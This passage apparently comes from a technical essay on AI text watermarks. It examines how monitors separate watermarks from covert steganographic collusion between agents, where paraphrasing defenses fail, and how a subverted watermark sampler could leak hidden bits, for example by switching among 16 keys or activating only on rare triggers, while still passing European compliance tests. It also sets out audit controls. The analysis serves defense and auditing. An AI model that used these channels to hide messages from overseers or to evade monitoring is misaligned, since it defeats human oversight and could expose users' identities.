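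A monitor with the key expects "overcast" to appear 75 times, so it would not flag that count. It would still flag a count of 90, which is about three and a half standard deviations higher. Once the monitor accounts for the watermark, it again flags clean text only 1% of the time, and the chance that a flag is correct returns to 0.9%. The monitor also needs the model's probabilities to make this comparison. A provider that has them can run a more thorough test, called a replay check.

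A watermark may not trigger a keyless test. If the watermark is distortion-free over a whole response, averaged over keys, a single marked text is statistically the same as an unmarked one to anyone without the key. Then ε is zero in the formula above, so the test flags marked text 1% of the time, just like clean text, and the 0.9% figure holds without the key.

This protection weakens when the monitor combines many texts made with one key, because the same tilts recur. Monitors of agent populations do this, and the detector in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion* includes watermark-style statistics. If all the agents use the same marked model, they share the same tilts, so shuffling their identities makes little difference. But if three of ten agents run on Claude and the others run on an unmarked model, those three share an unusual pattern and could appear to be colluding.

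The provider can rule this out with the key, but a company that builds agents on someone else's model usually can't. The company could instead collect ordinary output from the same model as a baseline, but only for contexts that come up often.

A monitor could also use Denamganaï's approach and watch what the recipient does. Rewording a message removes much of its watermark but shouldn't change the decision of an agent that can't read the watermark. The difference between recipient and outsider should therefore stay near zero for a watermark and rise for a hidden code. Denamganaï's scripted messages had no watermark, so this is a prediction rather than a result. The prediction would fail if the recipient could query a detector.

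### Rewriting hidden messages without losing the mark

An overseer can also try to destroy hidden messages without first detecting them, by having a trusted model reword everything. Denamganaï cites experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing limited their own schemes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte of English is a little over 200 tokens, which could hide about 300 bits without paraphrasing. However, in later experiments by other researchers, one-bit messages optimized to survive paraphrasing did so more than 90% of the time.

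Even a perfect paraphrase can't remove a message hidden in the choice of meaning. Motwani and colleagues prove that the entropy of the meaning limits how much information such a message can carry.

The effect of paraphrasing also depends on when it starts. In *Despite Instructions*, paraphrasing disrupted a channel that agents had already established. But when the paraphraser rewrote every message from the start, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate.

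In the tests described earlier, paraphrasing also hid the required watermark from the detector in most texts. An overseer who rewrites finished output may therefore remove the watermark, but leaving the text alone to protect it also preserves any hidden message. A more robust watermark doesn't solve this problem, because a sender could use the same design to make a hidden message more robust.

A provider can resolve this by rewriting the text before it leaves the system and watermarking the rewritten version. Software can't add a watermark like SynthID-Text to finished text, so the model that does the final rewrite has to use the watermarking sampler. Its output then carries a new watermark, even if the rewrite removed the previous one.

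European law requires marks on text that people will see but largely excludes messages between agents, so a provider could leave its internal messages unmarked. Its monitors would then not have to distinguish marks from hidden messages in that traffic. Anthropic marks everything its supported models write, so its monitors need the watermark key to tell the two apart.

Rewriting text only at the edge of the system doesn't remove hidden messages between agents inside it. Removing those requires rewriting the text at every step, and each rewrite adds another model run, a delay and a new chance of error. Motwani and colleagues warn that changing the meaning can also interfere with the agents' task. Some text, such as code, has to stay almost unchanged, although it also has less room for a hidden message.

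The last rewriter chooses every word that leaves the system, so it is in the best position to add a hidden message of its own. The paraphraser in *Despite Instructions* was another copy of the model that sent and received the secrets. A provider would do better to use a different model and give it only the text it has to rewrite. The provider should also keep the original text, because once the rewriter has destroyed a hidden message, a monitor that sees only the new version can't identify the sender.

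## What an audit of a watermark implementation can prove

The watermarking sampler chooses the final wording of a text, so anyone who tampers with it can add a message after every monitor has approved the content. Ruling that out requires an audit of the sampler itself. European law requires providers to test their marking software for other faults, but not for this kind of tampering.

### What the European tests measure

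The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires a provider to measure how often its detector is wrong, both on its own marked output and on other content. The provider repeats the measurement after ordinary changes, such as compressing an image, paraphrasing a text, or printing and scanning a page. It must also test deliberate attacks on the mark.

The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in March, contained a longer list:

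| | March draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in detection | Rates of false alarms and missed marks | Error rate |
| Errors in a payload | Share of bits decoded wrongly, if the mark has a payload | Not mentioned |
| Attacks to consider | Copying, removal, regeneration, modification, amortization | Copying, removal, regeneration, modification |
| Measure of attacks | Share of attacks that succeed | Same error measures as for other tests |
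| Test for an unintended payload | None | None |
| What authorities can request | All relevant information and access to the system | Compliance documents and access to the marking and detection software |

(In an amortization attack, the attacker does one difficult piece of work and reuses it to make many later attacks cheap.)

Neither version includes a test for a payload that shouldn't be there, and the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 don't add one. The listed attacks are all meant to make the detector give a wrong or misleading answer, but a hidden message leaves the answer correct. The Code also requires a check on whether someone has altered a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content", but the mark on a text with a hidden message is still accurate, because AI did write the text. Even the March draft's measurement of wrong bits would have covered only a payload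 the provider had declared.

A provider that hid a message in its watermark would break the Code's rule that detection results must include any additional information in the mark. But the prescribed tests would not reveal the breach. Until recognized benchmarks exist, providers use their own, and they can choose whether to involve outside experts.

Market surveillance authorities could look for a hidden payload, since they can request access to the marking software by giving reasons, but the guidelines set other priorities. For companies that signed the Code, supervisors will concentrate on whether they follow it. Other companies can expect more requests for access, but the stated purpose is to assess the same four qualities: effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability.

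### Software that passes every test and still leaks

Cryptographers have studied this kind of tampering for 30 years. Adam Young and Moti Yung proposed the idea in 1996 and called it kleptography, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field (Yeh, 2025). They considered a manufacturer that sells an encryption device as a sealed box. The device works correctly, but its output also contains the user's secret in a form that only the manufacturer can recover.

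In Young and Yung's design, only the manufacturer can read the leak. The device contains the manufacturer's public key and uses it to encrypt what it leaks. Someone who takes the device apart can find this key and learn that there is a leak, but can't read it. Others can't detect the leak from the device's output alone.

After Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) examined the same threat in ordinary encryption software. In the summary quoted in *Defending Against Algorithm Substitution Attacks* (Schneier, 2014), "big brother" replaces the real encryption program with one whose output looks normal to users but reveals their messages to him.

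This is possible because many encryption methods add fresh random bits, so the same message has many valid encrypted forms. The substituted program can generate several forms and send one that signals the next bit of the user's key, and the message will still decrypt correctly. At one bit per message, the program needs two attempts per message on average and leaks a 128-bit key in 128 messages.

Comparing only the program's outputs with those of a trustworthy program doesn't help. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) note in *Cliptography* that "crippling" attacks are possible even when nobody can distinguish the subverted system's output from that of a secure reference version. An attacker who subverts a watermarking sampler has many outputs to choose from. At 1.5 bits of entropy per token, a 200-token answer has roughly 2³⁰⁰ plausible versions, and a reader can't tell which one an untampered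 sampler would have produced.

### Why one valid output closes the channel

Bellare and colleagues summarize their lesson as "the danger of choice". They found that schemes that use random bits and keep no record of earlier messages are open to attack, while deterministic schemes that keep a record are not. The record can be a simple counter, which makes two identical messages look different when encrypted, without any random bits.

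Suppose the recipient's software accepts exactly one encrypted form of message number 57. A subverted program can't hide anything extra in that message, because any other form won't decrypt. In general, if a check accepts m different outputs for the same input, a sender can hide up to log₂ m bits in the choice among them, which is zero bits when m is 1.

*Kleptography trapdoor free cryptographic protocols* (Kovalenko and Kudin, 2018) reaches a similar remedy by starting from what the attacker needs. Young and Yung's type of leak requires a source of randomness inside the software, so one defense is to forbid the software from using its own randomness.

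Soon after the 2014 paper, other cryptographers found that its proof depends on the assumption that the substituted program's messages always decrypt. If decryption can fail on rare occasions, such as when the program receives one prearranged input, then no encryption scheme meets the definition, even if it is deterministic. In that example, a tester would have to guess the input to detect the substitution.

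The catch matters more for watermarks than for encryption, because a recipient notices when a message won't decrypt, but a reader can't tell from the text that the sampler wrongly chose "overcast" over "grey". Having only one valid output therefore protects a watermark only if somebody recomputes that output, as in the replay check described earlier.

### Controls for marks and metadata

Bellare and colleagues were writing about encryption. The table applies their principle, along with standard cryptographic tools, to the marks that AI providers use.

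| Control | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registered key | Which key should have marked a text | Secret use of other keys |
| Identifier computed from the content | That nobody picked the identifier freely | Small changes to the content that produce a wanted identifier |
| Committed or verifiable randomness | That the sampler used the prescribed random numbers | Messages in the model's own probabilities |
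| Independent builds | That a program matches its published source code | Faults in the source code, and servers that run a different program |
| Publicly detectable watermark | That a mark is genuine, to anyone who checks | Messages in word choices that the mark doesn't use |
| Proof of correct sampling | That the output follows from a particular model, prompt and key | Messages from the model itself, and outputs without a proof |

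Registering a key means depositing it, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, with an auditor before the provider uses it. Registration doesn't show how the provider chose the key, and subverted software could generate one that an attacker already knows. To prevent this, the provider and the auditor can each commit to a random number, then reveal both numbers and derive the key from the combination, so that neither controls the result alone.

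Computing identifiers from content would be compatible with the California and Chinese rules, which require an identifier but leave its value largely to the provider. The signing software could use the first 122 bits of a hash of the image, and an auditor with the file could repeat the calculation. But changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, so a sender can keep making invisible changes until the identifier starts with the bits of the hidden message. Each extra bit doubles the work. At a billion attempts per second, 30 bits take about a second and 60 bits take about 37 years. Hashing therefore cuts the channel from 122 bits to a few dozen. If a separate system numbered the files in order instead, the sender could not choose any bits of the identifier.

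A provider can commit to the seed for the sampler's random numbers before it sees the prompt and reveal the seed to an auditor later. The commitment stops the sampler from trying many seeds and keeping the one that produces a useful text. Someone could still choose the seed itself as a message, so the seed also has to come from a source the provider can't control.

A verifiable random function has a secret key and a matching public key, and exactly one correct output for each input. The provider uses the secret key to compute the output from, for example, the last four tokens, and attaches a short proof that anyone can check with the public key. An auditor can then confirm every random number used for a text without being able to compute the numbers for other texts. To check that the tokens were chosen correctly using those numbers, the auditor also needs the model's probabilities.

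The program on the server may also differ from the code that the auditor read. Independent builds reduce this risk. If several teams compile the same source code and get identical files, an attacker could have tampered with the result only by corrupting all of their tools in the same way. The auditor still needs evidence that the provider's servers run that file. Specialized hardware can supply this evidence, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

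A cryptographic proof of correct sampling would make most of the other controls on the sampler unnecessary, because it covers the calculation from prompt to token. The obstacle is speed. Sun, Li and Zhang showed in *zkLLM* (2024) that a proof can cover the whole calculation of a model with 13 billion parameters, but producing one took up to 15 minutes. Checking only randomly selected parts of the calculation is one way to reduce that time. Even a complete proof wouldn't show why the model made "overcast" likely.

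### One registered key, 16 in use

Suppose a provider registers one watermark key with an authority, but someone has altered the sampler to hold 16 keys, including the registered one. For each text, the sampler picks one of the 16, which sends log₂ 16 = 4 bits to an accomplice who has all the keys.

In theory, the accomplice needs very little text. Applying the formula of Li and colleagues with a 1% chance of naming a wrong key gives

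log₂(16 / 0.01) / 1.5 ≈ 7 tokens

This assumes an ideal watermark and an accomplice who knows the model's probabilities. A practical detector needs a couple of hundred tokens. Chen and colleagues measured SynthID-Text at 250 tokens and found that it detected 93.8% of marked texts, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. At those error rates, the accomplice would identify the right key more than nine times out of ten.

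An auditor with only the registered key sees something quite different. A text marked with any of the other 15 keys matches the registered key only by chance, so it looks unmarked. If the hidden messages are encrypted, the sampler uses each key equally often, and the registered detector flags

1/16 × 93.8% + 15/16 × 0.1% ≈ 6.0%

of the texts, when it should flag 93.8%. Five texts are enough to expose this. If the auditor raises an alarm when at least three of the five look unmarked, the chance of error is about 0.2% in either direction.

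But the auditor has to run the detector independently, because the provider's online detector could check each text against all 16 keys and correctly report almost every text as marked. To keep the overall false alarm rate at one in a thousand, it would need a stricter cut-off for each key, one false alarm in 16,000. The provider could then pass the Code's tests for detection errors while sending 4 bits in every text.

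Under the Code, a provider must supply a detection result on request, in a digitally signed file with a time stamp and a hash of the text. This requirement is meant for ordinary users, but it could also help an auditor. If the signed results repeatedly report a watermark in texts where the auditor finds none with the registered key, the auditor has evidence that would be hard for the provider to disown.

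### How compliant text weakens the test

A careful sender would use the registered key for most texts and the full set of 16 only for some. If a share f of texts carry hidden messages, the registered detector flags a share

p₁ = 0.938 − 0.878 × f

To keep both kinds of error at 1%, the auditor needs about

n = [2.33 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

texts, where p₀ is the honest rate of 0.938. The formula is an approximation for large samples, so the table's second row uses the exact calculation for five texts.

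| Texts with a hidden message | Texts the registered detector flags | Texts needed to reveal it | Hidden bits in that many texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | – | 0 |
| All | 6.0% | 5 | 20 |
| 10% | 85.0% | about 250 | about 100 |
| 1% | 92.9% | about 17,400 | about 700 |
| 0.1% | 93.7% | about 1.6 million | about 6,600 |

When hidden messages are already rare, a sender who sends them a tenth as often forces the auditor to check roughly 100 times as many texts to detect them. The sender therefore gets about ten times as many bits through before discovery. This is the square-root law from steganography, applied to whole texts.

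The larger sample sizes in the table are also optimistic, because they assume the auditor knows the honest rate exactly. Hiding messages in 1% of texts lowers the rate by 0.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' figures for two small models differ by 1.9 points at the same length, and a change in what customers ask about could easily shift the rate by a similar amount. Taking more samples doesn't solve this problem, so the auditor would need a baseline from a trusted sampler answering the same prompts.

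Longer texts are a better remedy. Suppose they are long enough that the detector misses an honest mark only once in 10,000, and that 1% of texts hide messages. An auditor who checks about 490 texts then has a 99% chance of including at least one with an unregistered key. An honest sampler would still have about a 5% chance of producing at least one miss in 490 texts, so the auditor would have to investigate each miss, preferably by replaying the text.

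These tests fail if the sampler uses the extra keys only for a particular customer or after a particular phrase. An auditor who writes the test prompts would see perfect compliance, however many texts the test included. Prearranged inputs like these also undermined the proof for encryption. To catch them, the auditor needs texts from real traffic, selected in a way the sampler can't predict.

The provider may have a good reason to use 16 keys, because alternating among them shrinks the watermark's average effect and makes it harder for outsiders to detect or copy. In the earlier one-layer example, a single key typically shifts the probability of "overcast" by about 18 percentage points, always in the same direction after the same four tokens. With 16 keys, the average shift falls to about 4 points.

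If the provider registered all 16 keys, the registered detectors would recognize every text, but the sampler could still send 4 bits by choosing which key to use. The provider therefore also has to register a rule for that choice, such as taking the keys in a fixed order according to a request number from a separate system. Each text then has one correct key, and an auditor who knows the request number can treat any other key as a violation.

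On this evidence, an audit can prove that a watermark contains no hidden choice only for outputs that the auditor recomputes in full. For other outputs, statistical tests can put an upper bound on how fast someone could send hidden messages, provided the auditor's samples resemble the texts that matter.

### Who should hold the key

The auditor in the example needs the registered key, and with a watermark like SynthID-Text, anyone with the key can also forge the mark. Publishing the key would let any researcher check the provider's output, but it would also let anyone make human writing look like Claude's or Gemini's, or test edits to watermarked text until the mark disappears.

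The European Commission's guidelines favor public, standardized detectors that ideally run on a person's own device. They allow providers to rely on their own detection services only until a common detector that is secure, protects privacy and runs locally becomes available. But the Code requires providers to restrict access to a detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the mark. If a watermark uses a single secret key, a determined user could extract the key from a detector that runs on their own device.

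Giving the key only to a regulator is simpler. The AI Act's confidentiality rules would apply, and the regulator could run the 16-key test without the provider's help. But the regulator would hold many companies' keys, which would create the same risk of theft as a shared detector.

Delayed publication might work better for some uses. A provider could publish a fingerprint of each month's key in advance and release the key itself a month after retiring it. Researchers could then examine old texts for signs of unregistered keys. However, the Code requires a replacement detector to recognize content that the provider marked earlier, so a forger could mark new text with a retired key and the detector would accept it as old. The detector would have to report which month's key it found, and people would have to treat marks from retired keys with suspicion.

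A publicly detectable watermark removes the conflict in principle. It works like a digital signature, with a private key for writing the mark and a public key for checking it. One way to build it is to sign a stretch of text and hide the signature in the wording of the text that follows.

The obstacle is length. At 1.5 bits per token, even a perfectly efficient scheme would need:

| Signature | Size in bits | Tokens needed to hold it, at least |
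|---|---|---|
| BLS (short form) | 384 | 256 |
| Ed25519 | 512 | 341 |
| RSA with a 2,048-bit key | 2,048 | 1,365 |

All three exceed the 200 tokens at which the European duty begins, even without counting the text to be signed or any error correction. Simmons's channel reappears if the signer can choose among several valid signatures for the same text. BLS avoids this because each text has only one valid signature under a given public key.

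Public detection also leaves the rest of the text unchecked. A 600-token answer at 1.5 bits per token has about 900 bits of entropy. If a BLS signature uses 384 of them, a corrupted sampler still has about 516 bits for other messages, and the public check still succeeds.

### Payloads and privacy

A hidden payload could also threaten users' anonymity. Four bits can't identify one customer among millions, but the sampler could spread an account number over several texts. Six texts would carry 24 bits, enough to distinguish almost 17 million accounts. Anyone with the 16 keys and six posts by the same anonymous author could then find the account behind them, even though the provider had promised that its watermark contains nothing about the user.

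Human rights groups object to declared payloads for similar reasons. In its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice*, WITNESS argued that signed metadata should contain no personally identifiable information by default. It warned that people disagree about what counts as personal data in this setting, so companies would follow different practices unless the Code gave explicit guidance. It also worried that countries without Europe's data protection law would copy the Code.

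WITNESS proposed requiring signatories to record information about the system, such as the tools and operations used, and to protect information that could lead back to a person. Separating the two would also help an auditor, because system information usually has a correct value to check against. A random-looking number is a problem for both privacy and auditing, because nobody can confirm that it is harmless without knowing how the software produced it.

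However, auditors' need for records conflicts with privacy. Replaying a text requires the original prompt, and catching a sampler that misbehaves only for certain customers requires real conversations. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* creates no general duty to keep prompts. Providers that choose to log content for detection must log only outputs, give users control over the log, and delete it once it has served its purpose.

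A provider could reduce the conflict by immediately replaying a random selection of responses inside its own systems and keeping only the results. Outsiders would then have to trust the machine that did the replaying, unless an independent evaluator controlled it. Auditors could also open accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts. This requires no one else's data, but it won't expose a sampler that activates only for one specific account.

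WITNESS also wanted companies to publish summaries of their compliance measures and test results, and to give further documents to anyone who asked, with trade secrets protected. The final Code's testing and compliance measures don't require publication. If they did, the public would learn how often each detector makes mistakes, but a provider with 16 keys in its detector could still report low error rates.
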